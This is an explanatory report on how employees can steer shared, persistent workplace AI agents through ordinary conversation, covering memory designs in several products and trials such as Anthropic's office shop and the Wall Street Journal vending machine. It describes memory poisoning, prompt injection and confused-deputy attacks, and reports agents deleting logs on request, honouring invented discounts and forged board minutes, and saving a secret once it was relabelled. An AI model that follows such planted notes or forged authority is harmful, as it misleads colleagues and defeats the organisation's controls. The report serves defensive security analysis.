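# Insider influence on persistent AI agents through ordinary workplace interaction

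## Persistent workplace agents and the people who use them

A persistent workplace agent is an AI system that uses software tools to do tasks for an organisation and keeps information between sessions. Companies connect these agents to email, chat channels, calendars, code and internal records, and several employees often share one. Anyone with permission to talk to a shared agent can correct it, give it documents or rate its answers, and some of that input may change what the agent later does for other people. Insider influence occurs when someone with legitimate access changes an agent's behaviour in this way through ordinary use.

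### From language model to agent

An agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. The model's output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model responds roughly as its developers want. The weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so a conversation reaches the model only as input. That input has a size limit, called the context window. Information such as the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, a document or the earlier part of the chat can affect the next response only if it is in that window as text.

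A model alone produces only text. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency NIST, describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools. The scaffolding turns the model's output into an operation, such as sending an email or running a command, and puts the result back into the context window so that the model can produce the next step. ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, wrote *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) with five partner agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It also lists external data sources, planning workflows and memory as parts of an agent.

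Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish short-term memory, which ends with the session, from long-term memory, which is kept in a store outside the model. A write function uses something in the context to update the store. A retrieval function later takes a query and selects the stored entries that seem relevant, and the scaffolding places them in the context window. This adds text to later sessions without changing the model's weights.

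Suppose an employee in purchasing tells an agent on Monday that a certain supplier's invoices need no second approval. If the agent has no long-term memory, the remark is lost when the session ends. When a colleague asks the agent to pay that supplier on Thursday, the model starts from the same weights, the same standing instructions and the colleague's request, without Monday's remark. This protection is incomplete because the effects of Monday's session can outlast it. The agent may have sent an email, or edited a shared procedures document that it may read again on Thursday. But the email and the edit leave a record in the organisation's systems, where other people can come across it.

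A persistent agent with a shared store needs no such detour. The scaffolding saves Monday's remark as a note, then adds the note to the context window when the colleague's request on Thursday matches it. The colleague may never see the note. Dash and colleagues add that current systems have no robust way to track the provenance of stored entries (who supplied them, when and by what route), and that agents treat what they retrieve as trusted knowledge. Sharing matters as much as persistence, because an agent that keeps a separate memory for each person would carry the remark only into the purchaser's own later sessions.

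### Who counts as an insider

The term "insider" comes from security practice. *Defining Insider Threats*, a page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), applies it to anyone who "has or had authorized access to or knowledge of an organization's resources", including contractors, vendors and repair staff. It defines insider threat as the threat that such a person will use that access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm. The *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021), from the CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon University, defines it in much the same way and also includes people whose access has ended. Persistent agents add a new reason to include former insiders, since a note that an employee left in an agent's memory can keep affecting what the agent does after the employee has gone.

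A malicious insider means to harm the organisation or to profit at its expense. CISA mentions grievances over promotions and bonuses among the motives. Such a person might give a shared agent a false bank account for a supplier, then wait for a colleague to ask it to pay that supplier. A careless insider usually knows the rules but ignores them. CISA gives the example of a negligent employee who lets someone follow them through a secure door. With a shared agent, a careless insider might paste last year's price list into the chat without checking the date. A well-meaning insider makes a mistake while trying to help.

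The well-meaning insider is the hardest to place in the official categories. CISA's closest category is the accidental threat, which it illustrates with slips such as mistyping an email address or clicking a bad link. The Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA) has a broader category, the unintentional insider, which covers anyone who causes harm, or substantially raises the chance of serious future harm, "without malicious intent". The overview *Malicious Insider Threats*, from the University of Nebraska at Omaha's repository, divides non-malicious insiders into those who make an honest mistake and those who lack care. It suggests better training or procedures for the first group and stronger worker engagement for the second. An employee who teaches an agent a wrong procedure in good faith has made a mistake, but it differs from a slip because the employee intends the agent to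 adopt the procedure and use it with everyone, and is wrong only about the procedure itself. General advice to be careful might not help, because the employee has no reason to suspect a problem.

Established insider research offers little direct evidence on this kind of influence. Gardner and colleagues draw on more than 3,000 incidents in which a court convicted the perpetrator or found them liable, and a misleading remark to an agent would rarely lead to either outcome. CISA revised its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide in September 2026, for the first time since 2020. According to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), the new AI material covers AI used to manipulate or deceive employees, and Infosecurity Magazine describes it similarly. This is the reverse of employees manipulating an AI system. Some of the security executives SecureWorld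 interviewed would also count AI agents themselves as insiders. The older sense, which covers only people, is more useful here because it distinguishes the person who exerts the influence from the system that receives it.

### What a conversation can change

ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a scenario in which a malicious insider misuses an agent just by making a request. An organisation uses the agent to install security patches and has given it broad write access across company devices. The insider asks it to patch every device and adds, "please clean up the firewall logs". The agent installs the patches and deletes the logs, which its permissions allow even though the insider is outside the privileged IT group. The agencies call this pattern the confused deputy, in which a user with few privileges gets a highly privileged agent to do what the user could not do directly.

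This is a single bad action. The loss of the logs may be serious, but the agent itself is unchanged, so when the next employee asks for a patch, it provides only the patch.

An insider could also phrase the request as a habit, by telling the agent that the team always clears the firewall logs after patching. If the agent saves that sentence to memory, a colleague's innocent request for a patch can retrieve it months later, though a question about holiday dates probably would not. The effect also depends on the type of record. Dash and colleagues distinguish facts, records of past tasks and reusable procedures, and they regard procedures as the higher-impact target because an agent follows a procedure step by step, whereas a fact only informs its reasoning.

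A changed setting or instruction can affect an agent even when no request matches it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes agents whose operating instructions were stored in plain files, which the software added to the context on every turn and the agents could edit during a conversation. A line about clearing logs in such a file would be in the model's context for every task and every user. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), an article from the software-security non-profit OWASP, extends the concern to configuration files and to hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set points in an agent's work. It draws on a case in which Cisco researchers reached a coding agent's memory, hooks and system prompt through one routine software installation. A saved memory can also have nearly the force of a rule. One of the two agents that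 Dash and colleagues tested loads its saved memories into its standing instructions at the start of each session.

Changing the model's weights is the deepest kind of change, and conversation alone does not cause it. Someone has to collect the messages or ratings and train the model on them. Preference tuning makes the model more likely to give responses that people rated highly and less likely to give those they rated poorly. Online learning updates the weights from use after deployment, continuously or in frequent rounds. If enough staff gave good ratings to patch reports that left out the state of the logs, the model could come to omit it routinely. An administrator could not fix this by deleting a note or an instruction, and would have to restore an earlier version of the model or retrain it. NIST's notice similarly distinguishes deliberate attacks at training time from those at inference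 time, when the finished model is in use.

### Memory poisoning and prompt injection

Much of the security literature on agents concerns prompt injection, in which hostile text enters the context window and the model follows it as an instruction. ASD's ACSC gives the example of a phishing email whose hidden purpose is to make an email-monitoring agent download malware. The text affects the model only in the current session, unless it enters the context window again.

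Memory poisoning puts false or harmful content into long-term memory, where it can affect later behaviour. As Dash and colleagues point out, one successful write is enough, and the attacker need not be present when the content takes effect. An attacker can use prompt injection to make the write. In one of their examples, a web page contains an instruction to remember that the user prefers to skip two-factor verification, and the agent stores this as a preference. Other poisoned content contains no instructions. For example, a network administration document mentions that staff routinely re-enter their credentials at a certain address to keep their WiFi connection, and the agent stores this as a fact about the network.

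Content of the latter sort is hard to catch with tools made for prompt injection. Dash and colleagues tested four such detectors, and the one with the best balance of hits and false alarms flagged 84% of the attacks that carried an explicit signal, such as a command, but only 42.5% of those that did not. Attacks without such a signal contain no hostile phrasing to detect, and the sentence about WiFi would be legitimate content if it were true.

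Their benchmark also measures separately whether malicious content enters memory and whether it then affects a later session. Across 3,240 test cases with a single underlying model, GPT-OSS-120B, the content entered memory in 34% of attempts on one agent, OpenClaw, and 67% on the other, Hermes. Where it did enter, it shaped a later session in 17% of cases on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Much of the gap is due to design, because Hermes saves more freely and loads its memories automatically, whereas OpenClaw has to search for them. The 34% entry rate greatly overstates how often attacks change OpenClaw's behaviour.

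These numbers describe attacks by outsiders. Dash and colleagues assume an outsider who plants text in web pages, documents and emails, and they exclude attackers who act as users and memory that several users share. A common kind of workplace agent has shared memory and can be attacked by its own users. An employee's message reaches the agent as a user's request, which the agent is meant to act on, so the employee doesn't need to hide instructions in other content. Insiders should therefore find it easier to write to the agent's memory than the outsiders in this benchmark did, though the benchmark cannot show how much easier.

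### When influence is legitimate

Organisations want staff to teach their agents, because an agent that took no corrections would repeat its errors to everyone. But staff can manipulate an agent just as effectively through the same channel. A manipulation may be worded exactly like a correction, so the difference has to lie in the circumstances. Three criteria cover most of that difference.

Authority is the right, by role, to decide the matter for everyone the change will affect. Permission to talk to the agent does not give someone this authority, just as an ordinary computer account does not make someone a privileged user, Gardner and colleagues' term for a person authorised to perform security functions that other users may not. Openness means that the people affected, or at least those who are responsible for the agent, can find out about the change and who made it. Service to the organisation's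 purpose means that the change helps the agent do the job the organisation deployed it to do, rather than serving a private aim of the speaker's.

An engineer might notice that the agent keeps giving 14 March as a release date, and write in the project channel that the date has moved to 21 March, with a link to the schedule. The engineer may have no authority to set release dates, but is only reporting a decision by someone who does, and the link lets anyone check it. The message is also open and helps the project, so it is legitimate influence, and would be even if the engineer had misread the schedule. The criteria for legitimacy cover who may change what, and how, but not whether the change is correct. An honest error like this can still mislead every colleague who asks about the release.

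A salesperson tells the same agent, over several weeks, that certain customers are strategic and should get the fastest replies and first claim on new leads. All of them are the salesperson's own accounts. The salesperson has the authority to direct how the agent drafts messages to those customers, but not how it divides leads among colleagues, whose only sign of the change is that they get fewer leads. Purpose alone is a weak test of whether the influence is legitimate, because the salesperson may sincerely believe that these accounts are the company's best prospects, and most people can find a way to see their own interest as their employer's. The same instruction would have been company policy if the salesperson had argued for it at a team meeting and the sales director had then given it to the agent.

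The manager who quietly tells the agent to skip a safety check is the hardest of the three cases. Managers do direct work, and this one may have a respectable motive: perhaps the check is redundant and the delay is costing money. But managing a team does not give someone authority over the check, which often belongs to a separate safety or quality function so that people under delivery pressure cannot waive it. Giving the instruction quietly also removes the last chance for anyone to object. If the check was useless, the manager could easily have asked its owner openly to waive it. The agent may well have the technical permissions to skip the check, in which case the manager can use it as a confused deputy, just as a junior employee could.

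Openness has limits, since an employee who discovers that an agent is helping a manager hide fraud has good reason not to announce it in the shared channel. The employee would still meet the criterion by reporting it confidentially to whoever is responsible for the agent, but not by secretly adding a counter-instruction to the agent's memory.

A technical safeguard cannot establish from a message's text alone whether the sender has authority over the matter. The agent sees the engineer, the salesperson and the manager each as a few lines under a display name, and Shapira and colleagues warn against taking a displayed identity for verified authority. Even a verified name would not be enough unless the organisation had also kept a record, accessible to the software, of who decides the release date, the division of leads and the safety check.

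## How a shared agent stores and recalls what staff tell it

An employee's message reaches a shared agent under a display name. The agent usually carries a note about the message into later sessions rather than the message itself, so the name may be gone by the time the message affects a colleague. Products differ in who decides what the note contains and who can read or correct it. Claude Tag, which brings Anthropic's Claude model into the workplace chat program Slack, is a useful example because Anthropic publishes the product's memory rules in some detail.

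A company's Slack workspace is divided into public channels, which any regular employee can join, and private channels, which require an invitation. Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works* describes an agent that has its own accounts for the company's tools and that anyone in a channel can put to work by typing @Claude. Administrators decide which tools the agent can use in each channel. The most senior administrators have a role called Owner.

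### Reading the message

Suppose the purchasing employee from the earlier example writes to Claude on Monday in a public channel about suppliers: "As far as I know, we don't need a second approval for this supplier's invoices until the new payment system is running."

The message is certain to get a response because it mentions Claude, but Claude might have read it even without the mention. Until August 2026, a small classifier looked at each new message on its own and decided whether Claude should act. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) announced the classifier's removal. Claude now considers messages from across the channel, along with its memory and standing instructions, and then replies, opens a thread, adds the message to work already under way, or stays silent. Two colleagues talking to each other can therefore give it information without meaning to. By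 default, though, Claude stops reading a channel's top-level messages once about 100 have arrived since it last posted there, and starts again when someone mentions it.

If someone mentions Claude partway through a thread, Claude receives only a window of the thread's messages, without other bots' replies. In a long discussion, an important caveat can fall outside that window. Claude also isn't notified when someone deletes a reply, and it keeps the version it has read. If the purchaser realises a minute later that the remark was wrong, they need to post a correction rather than just delete it.

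Anthropic's *Data lifecycle and deletion* lists the messages Claude saw and who sent them among the contents of a session transcript, so the speaker's identity is still available at this stage. The transcript does not establish the speaker's authority, and neither do Claude's access rules, because they depend on the channel and give everyone in it the same tools. An administrator can bar some staff from using Claude, in which case Anthropic marks their thread replies as context that Claude should not act on, but that mark reflects who may use Claude and does not show who controls invoices.

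### Turning the message into a note

If the purchaser writes "remember for this channel", they are telling Claude to save something. Otherwise Claude decides whether to save anything, since Anthropic also has it save facts on its own while it works, such as decisions the channel has made. In both cases Claude chooses the wording of the entry. Anthropic calls memory "a curated note, not a transcript" and advises users to keep saved instructions short. When someone attaches a document and names what to remember, Claude saves those details and not the file.

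The agent might shorten the purchaser's message to "No second approval for this supplier's invoices", leaving out the hedge, the time limit and who said it. A careful note would keep all three, but the purchaser may never check it. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) points out that memory events usually happen asynchronously from user interactions, which weakens the usual practice of having a person approve each step.

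Two research designs show how software can automate this step. One is Mem0, a memory layer that developers add to their own agents. In the version Chhikara and colleagues published in 2025, a language model receives the latest exchange, a summary of the conversation and some recent messages, and returns a list of facts worth keeping. The software turns each fact into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near one another, and finds the stored memories closest to it. The model then decides whether to add the new fact, update an old one, delete an old one that the new fact contradicts, or change nothing.

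In a shared store, that last comparison can set one colleague's statement against another's. If the finance director had earlier established that all invoices need two approvals, the purchaser's remark contradicts that rule, and the model may delete the rule. The design compares the two statements but has no separate step for weighing who made them. This is reasonable for a personal assistant, whose user moves house or changes diet and wants the newer fact to replace the old one, but among colleagues the newer statement may come from someone who knows less.

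A-Mem, which Xu, Liang and colleagues also described in 2025, keeps more of the original. Each note holds the content of the interaction, its time, keywords, tags, a description written by the model, an embedding and links to related notes. No field records the speaker, so the name is kept only if the text includes it. The software finds related notes by comparing embeddings *a* and *b* using cosine similarity, *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which approaches 1 as the two vectors point in the same direction. The model selects which of the nearest notes to link to the new one, and may rewrite their descriptions and tags to reflect it. One employee's message can therefore change how the system describes, and later finds, a note that came from someone else.

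Claude Tag's notes can include a link to the message a fact came from. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Tag*, published in July 2026, describes hands-on tests in which researchers had Claude save a harmless made-up fact. When a different user later asked about it, Claude repeated the fact word for word and linked to the original message. A reader who follows such a link can see who wrote the message and judge whether that person was in a position to know. However, the test covered only one planted fact, which Claude had stored verbatim, so it doesn't show how often links survive when Claude condenses a long discussion.

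The same researchers asked Claude to save a value they described as an access code. Claude refused, warning that team memory is shared, but saved the value once they described it as non-sensitive. Claude was judging whether to save the value, and the speaker's description was enough to change its decision.

### Channel notes and workspace notes

Claude can save a note to a channel's notes or to the workspace notes. Public and private channels alike have a separate set of notes, and Claude consults a channel's set whenever it does a task there. These hold local matters such as the channel's conventions, its decisions and who owns what. Workspace notes hold what applies across the company, such as organisation-wide conventions, and Claude reads them in every channel in the workspace.

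Anyone in a channel can save, read and correct its notes by talking to Claude there, and according to Anthropic's introductory guide, an instruction from one person applies to everyone in the channel. A finance colleague can have Claude fix the purchaser's error, but the purchaser can also have Claude remove a correct note that the colleague left. Anthropic also suggests a weekly routine in which Claude reviews a channel's notes and drops those that no longer apply. In a channel that adopts this routine, Claude helps decide which notes to delete as well as which to save.

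Claude can add to workspace notes from any public channel but not from a private one, where everything it saves goes into that channel's own notes. Workspace notes have a much wider effect than channel notes, and which kind the purchaser's remark becomes can depend on how the model interprets a single sentence. "We don't need a second approval" could describe one team's habit or the company's policy. Writing "remember for this channel" removes the ambiguity, but someone making a passing remark has no particular reason to add that. An Owner can view, edit or delete both kinds of notes in the administration settings.

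Much of what people have written about the product predates these rules. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works* described memory from public channels as shared across the workspace, and did not separate a public channel's notes from the workspace's as the current rules do. Pluto Security ran its tests under that earlier arrangement. The user who retrieved the planted fact had never belonged to the channel where it originated, and Claude later offered the fact in answer to an open-ended question that did not mention it. A planted fact can still reach people outside the channel if Claude files it as a workspace note, but it should not if Claude files it as a channel note.

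Claude keeps separate notes for each one-to-one direct message conversation. It does not work in channels with guests from outside the company, such as contractors, unless an administrator allows it. Under the "Channel only" setting, Claude neither reads nor saves workspace notes while a guest is present, but it will change the channel's own notes if a guest asks.

### How a public note reaches a private channel

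If Claude took the purchaser's remark for company policy and saved it as a workspace note on Monday, it will read that note on Thursday when a colleague in the finance team's private channel asks it to pay the supplier, because it reads workspace notes everywhere. It will do so even though nobody in that channel has mentioned the approval rule, and the purchaser may not be a member or know the channel exists.

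The finance team cannot correct the shared note from its private channel. If a member tells Claude there that these invoices do need a second approval, Claude saves the statement to that channel's notes. The team's sessions then contain two conflicting notes, and every other channel still has only the wrong one. To correct the shared note, someone has to raise the matter in a public channel or ask an Owner to edit the file.

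This asymmetry exists for good reason, since it stops confidential matters in a private channel from reaching the rest of the company. In Pluto Security's tests, a fact saved in a private channel did not surface in a public one. But the rule does not stop errors in public channels from reaching private ones. Computer security has dealt with this conflict since the 1970s. The Bell–LaPadula model protects secrets by letting people with high clearance read less sensitive files but not write to them. Kenneth Biba then observed that protecting the accuracy of important records calls for the reverse, so that trusted processes do not take in less trusted data. Claude Tag's memory follows the Bell–LaPadula pattern, so the channels where a company does its most sensitive work take in notes from any public channel where Claude works.

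If a channel is later made private, the workspace notes that Claude saved while it was public remain, and Anthropic directs anyone who wants them removed to an Owner. As of August 2026, deleting a channel in Slack deleted its sessions and channel notes but not its contributions to the workspace notes, and deactivating an employee's Slack account deleted nothing. An organisation can set a retention period after which inactive sessions disappear, so a note may remain after the transcript showing who made the original remark is gone.

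### Instructions that outrank memory

Anthropic's *Customize Claude Tag* divides the agent's configuration into four layers. Connectors and plugins determine what Claude can do, and instructions and memory shape how it does it. Instructions rank above memory, so if the finance channel's instructions require a second approval for every invoice, Claude should follow them over the purchaser's note.

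How much protection this gives depends on who can write the instructions. They are entered in a field called Channel instructions on each channel's settings page. According to Anthropic, anyone in the channel who also belongs to the company's Claude organisation can edit that field, unless an administrator has restricted editing to administrators. By default, many of the people who can write a note can therefore also write the instruction that overrides it. An employee is unlikely to edit a settings page by accident in the middle of a conversation, so this arrangement helps substantially with well-meaning insiders but does little to hinder malicious ones.

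The ranking also matters only when an instruction conflicts with a note. Channel instructions about tone and report formats do not contradict the purchaser's note, and a company cannot write instructions against every mistaken belief its staff might hold. A correction made in the instructions takes effect only in new threads, because a running thread keeps the instructions it started with. Anthropic describes custom instructions as guidance rather than an enforced guardrail, as Pluto Security reports, and recommends access controls for actions that Claude must not take.

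Staff can use ordinary conversation to set many preferences that rank below the instructions. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Customize Claude Tag* gave examples of changes that members could make without an administrator, including "ask before posting anything longer than a screen" and a request for a digest every morning at nine. Since August, Claude has consulted its memory when deciding whether to join a conversation, so a saved preference about when to speak can now influence it before anyone asks it for anything.

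### From note to action

Mem0 and A-Mem embed each new request and fetch the stored entries nearest to it. Claude Tag seems to keep all of a channel's notes in view instead. Anthropic describes Claude as reading a channel's notes while it works there, and warns that long entries "crowd out everything else", which suggests that the notes share the context window with one another and with the task. If so, the note would be in view however the finance colleague worded Thursday's request.

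If someone asks, Claude can also list the channel's past sessions and read their transcripts, though it cannot search across them for a phrase. Telling Claude to forget a note removes the entry from what it reads as memory, but Claude can still find the remark in the transcript of the original conversation. The remark also remains in the Slack message unless its author has deleted it.

With the note in its context, the model decides whether the note applies to the payment and how far to rely on it. It might mention the note to the colleague, who could then object, or it might treat the matter as settled. Before Claude acts, a permission checker running on a second model, Claude Sonnet 5, reviews the action and can flag or stop it. Administrators can pre-approve particular actions with a plain sentence, and the checker then lets those through. If paying suppliers is routine in the finance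 channel, the payment may look normal on review, because the mistake is in the reason for skipping the approval.

By this point, the visible names are Claude's and the finance colleague's, not the purchaser's. In channels, Claude normally acts through its own service accounts, so the payment system records Claude. When Claude posts a message outside the thread where it is working, it adds a line naming whoever last addressed it in that thread, which on Thursday is the finance colleague. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Tag*, described a log of everything Claude had done and who requested each task, but by December 2026 Anthropic was telling administrators that no such per-action log exists. Even a complete log would list Thursday's request under the colleague's name. To identify the purchaser, an investigator would have to work out that a note had influenced the payment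 and then trace the note to Monday's conversation.

### Agents that edit their own files

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al.) used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers. OpenClaw stores nearly everything as plain text files. One file holds selected long-term memories, a dated log records each day's events, and other files hold the agent's operating instructions, its persona and information about its user. The agent can search the memory files. When a long conversation is about to outgrow the context window, the software prompts the agent to save anything important, then compresses the text.

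OpenClaw differs from Claude Tag mainly in that its agent can edit its instructions as well as its memories, and a user can ask it to do either in conversation. In Claude Tag, the purchaser's remark enters memory, and someone would have to open a settings page to make it a channel instruction. In OpenClaw, the agent might write the remark into its log, where a later session would have to search for it, or into the instruction file that the software loads on every turn. This choice greatly affects the remark's influence, and the model makes it while trying to help whoever is talking.

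Plain files help anyone investigating afterwards. Whoever controls the computer can open them and read exactly what the model will read, and a version-control system would show when each line was added. But the history would list the agent as the author of every change, so the investigator would still need the conversation log to learn who asked for it.

### How rival products divide the same powers

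Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office work, by contrast keeps a separate memory for each user. Microsoft says Copilot infers details such as a user's role and common tasks from that user's chats and from work data, then uses them to shape its responses to that user. Microsoft (2025), in a timetable updated in September 2026, planned to make memory based on chat history generally available from the middle of that month. If a purchaser gave Copilot false information about approvals, the resulting memory would affect only Copilot's responses to that purchaser.

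Colleagues can still have some influence over what another user's Copilot remembers. In a scenario that Microsoft bases on cases reported by security researchers, a user opens a shared document containing hidden instructions. Days later, an unrelated conversation triggers them, and Copilot updates its memory with the attacker's content. Only that user's assistant is affected, but the content need not come from anything the user said. Copilot also builds memories from messages and emails, and these can be awkward to correct. According to *Enhanced Personalization via Communication Memory in Copilot*, a Microsoft notice copied by the IT firm itelio, users can view these memories and their sources but can delete one only by deleting the original message or email.

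OpenAI's workspace agents, which teams build in ChatGPT and can also deploy in Slack, combine both approaches. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), each agent has a separate memory for each user in ChatGPT and for each channel in Slack, and does not cross-reference the two. What someone tells an agent in ChatGPT can therefore inform only its later conversations with that person, while what they tell it in a Slack channel can inform its answers to everyone who uses it there. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, people with "Can chat" access can view an agent's instructions, but only editors and the owner can change them. By default, Claude Tag gives channel members more control over instructions than OpenAI gives people with "Can chat" access.

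| Memory | Who can write | Who is affected | Who can inspect | Who can delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Tag, channel notes | Anyone in the channel, by talking to Claude; Claude on its own initiative | Everyone who uses Claude in that channel | Anyone in the channel, by asking; an Owner | Anyone in the channel, by asking; an Owner |
| Claude Tag, workspace notes | Claude, while working in any public channel | Everyone who uses Claude in any channel of the workspace, except while guests are present | An Owner; staff indirectly, through Claude's answers | An Owner |
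| Microsoft 365 Copilot memory | Copilot, from one user's chats and work data | That user | The user; administrators, through search tools | The user, in some cases only by deleting the source; administrators |
| OpenAI workspace agent in ChatGPT | One user, through conversations with the agent | That user | Administrators, through logs of memory events | OpenAI logs deletions but names no role |
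| OpenAI workspace agent in Slack | People who use the agent in the channel | Everyone who uses the agent in that channel | Administrators, through logs of memory events | OpenAI logs deletions but names no role |

Microsoft lets administrators search, export and delete users' Copilot memories, but not set them to expire after a fixed time. OpenAI's two documents cover who can edit an agent in more detail than who can read its memory, and neither describes how an ordinary member of a Slack channel would find or remove a bad entry. Claude Tag is more open in this respect because the purchaser's colleagues can ask Claude what it remembers about their channel and have it corrected immediately, though this depends on one of them thinking to ask.

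## Recorded cases of staff steering an agent by talking to it

In three trials, people tried to persuade a persistent agent to do things while it controlled real money or tools. Anthropic ran one in its offices, The Wall Street Journal hosted one in its newsroom, and a group centred on Northeastern University ran one in a laboratory. The participants knew it was an experiment, and many were trying to make it fail. Their successes show that people with no special access can change an agent's behaviour, but give little indication of how often employees would do so in an ordinary office.

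### The office shop

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety company, opened a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and nicknamed Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt over Slack with its customers, who were Anthropic employees. The shop's full history was too long for the context window, so Claudius kept notes, including its balance and expected cash flow.

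Anthropic reports that employees tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, but ordinary haggling persuaded it to issue numerous discount codes. It then let many other customers use those discounts to reduce prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. Lewis-Kraus reports in the New Yorker article *What Is Claude?* that employees made up some of the codes themselves, and that one employee got 100% off.

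A discount code has a longer effect than a single free bag of chips, because colleagues who never argued with the agent can use it too. The shop's worst losses, however, had a different cause and required no deception. On one day in April, cheap sales of tungsten cubes cut Claudius's net worth by 17%, mostly because it had quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost.

Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, recalls in CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* that a team member got $200 out of Claudius by falsely saying it had already promised a discount. The payment was a one-off, but the method could work on any agent that cannot reliably look up its own commitments. Anthropic named learning and memory among the main weaknesses of the first version of Claudius.

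Claudius also failed to retain good advice. An Anthropic employee pointed out that it was offering employees a 25% discount even though they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius praised the point and, after more discussion, announced that it would simplify its prices and abolish discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it far too willing to grant users' requests. If so, a note recording the new policy might not have preserved it, because Claudius would still have been inclined to agree when the next customer asked for a discount.

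Other suggestions had more lasting effects. An employee proposed that the shop take pre-orders for specialised items, and Claudius announced a "Custom Concierge" service to everyone in its Slack channel. The tungsten craze began with one light-hearted request, which led to a run of orders for what Claudius called specialty metal items. The pre-order suggestion was legitimate influence, since the employee made it openly and it helped the shop serve its customers, but Claudius adopted it as readily as it honoured an invented discount code.

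### An AI manager for the AI shopkeeper

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a second phase in which Claudius ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for its stock, and it had software for tracking customers and orders. Anthropic also gave it a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on financial decisions. Anthropic added no new defences against manipulation.

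After the manager arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. The manager refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up revenue entirely. Refunds and credits had therefore replaced some of the discounts and free items, and Anthropic concedes that the shop may have started to make money in spite of the manager.

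The trial had no comparison shop without a manager, so nobody can tell how much of the 80% fall the manager caused. Anthropic changed the tools and instructions in the same period, and credits much of the improvement to a rule requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery times before answering a request. Employees had also grown tired of pressing for deals. Anthropic thinks the manager had many of the same blind spots as Claudius because both ran on the same model. If so, the manager would be a poor check on whether a customer's story was true.

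When Claudius held a vote on what to call the new manager, an employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague convinced Claudius, without offering any evidence, that their whole part of the organisation had voted for that name. The colleague then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius seems to have confused naming the manager with choosing one, and announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive. The people running the experiment had to restore Seymour Cash.

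The effect outlasted the conversation, since ending it took outside intervention. Anthropic does not explain whether the supposed result was in Claudius's notes or only in its current context. The trick needed no technical knowledge. Anyone in the office could claim to speak for a group, and Claudius counted the claim as the group's votes.

Staff also convinced Claudius to end all its messages with a particular emoji or sign-off. This was harmless, but it is the clearest example in Project Vend of a few employees giving the agent a habit that affected everyone it dealt with. Anthropic does not report how the habit was stored or how long it lasted. Staff could create a more consequential habit in the same way, such as recommending a particular supplier in every message.

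Other employees stopped some mistakes early. An engineer asked Claudius to fix a price in advance for a large purchase of onions in January, and both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported thefts from the refrigerator, Claudius offered that person a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, and backed down after a colleague objected that it had no authority to hire. Both errors were brief because someone who knew better could see them, and an agent making the same promises in a private conversation would not have had that help.

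### The newsroom trial

By late 2025 the novelty had worn off at Anthropic, so it took Claudius to people outside the company. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), by Joanna Stern, describes Claudius's three weeks in the paper's newsroom, starting in mid-November. Claudius started with $1,000 and instructions to make a profit. At first it ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model from the first phase, and only a handful of people could talk to it. It refused to order a PlayStation 5, cigarettes or underwear.

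The newspaper then opened the Slack channel to nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, sent Claudius more than 140 messages over several hours, trying to persuade it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. Claudius eventually announced a two-hour event with everything free. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, then invented a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and told Claudius that it was breaking the rule. He demanded that it stop charging, and Claudius set every price to zero.

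The changed prices were settings in the checkout system, so they applied to every customer until someone altered them, whether or not Claudius remembered why it had changed them. Around the same time, Claudius bought the PlayStation it had ruled out, along with a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. Each purchase at that stage needed approval from Stern, who was taking part in the experiment and had little reason to object. The shop ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

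After a week, Anthropic switched to its second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and a manager, Seymour Cash. The manager ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius turned down price cuts and special requests. Long then posted a PDF that purported to show that the business was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the newspaper's employees. She added forged minutes of a meeting at which the board had supposedly suspended the manager's power to approve decisions and halted all for-profit sales.

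Claudius recognised the forgery and told the manager that the minutes looked like an attempt at fraud. The manager replied that Long must get one of four named colleagues to confirm the meeting, but Stern's article mentions no such confirmation. After further discussion between the two agents, the manager accepted the board's decision and everything became free again.

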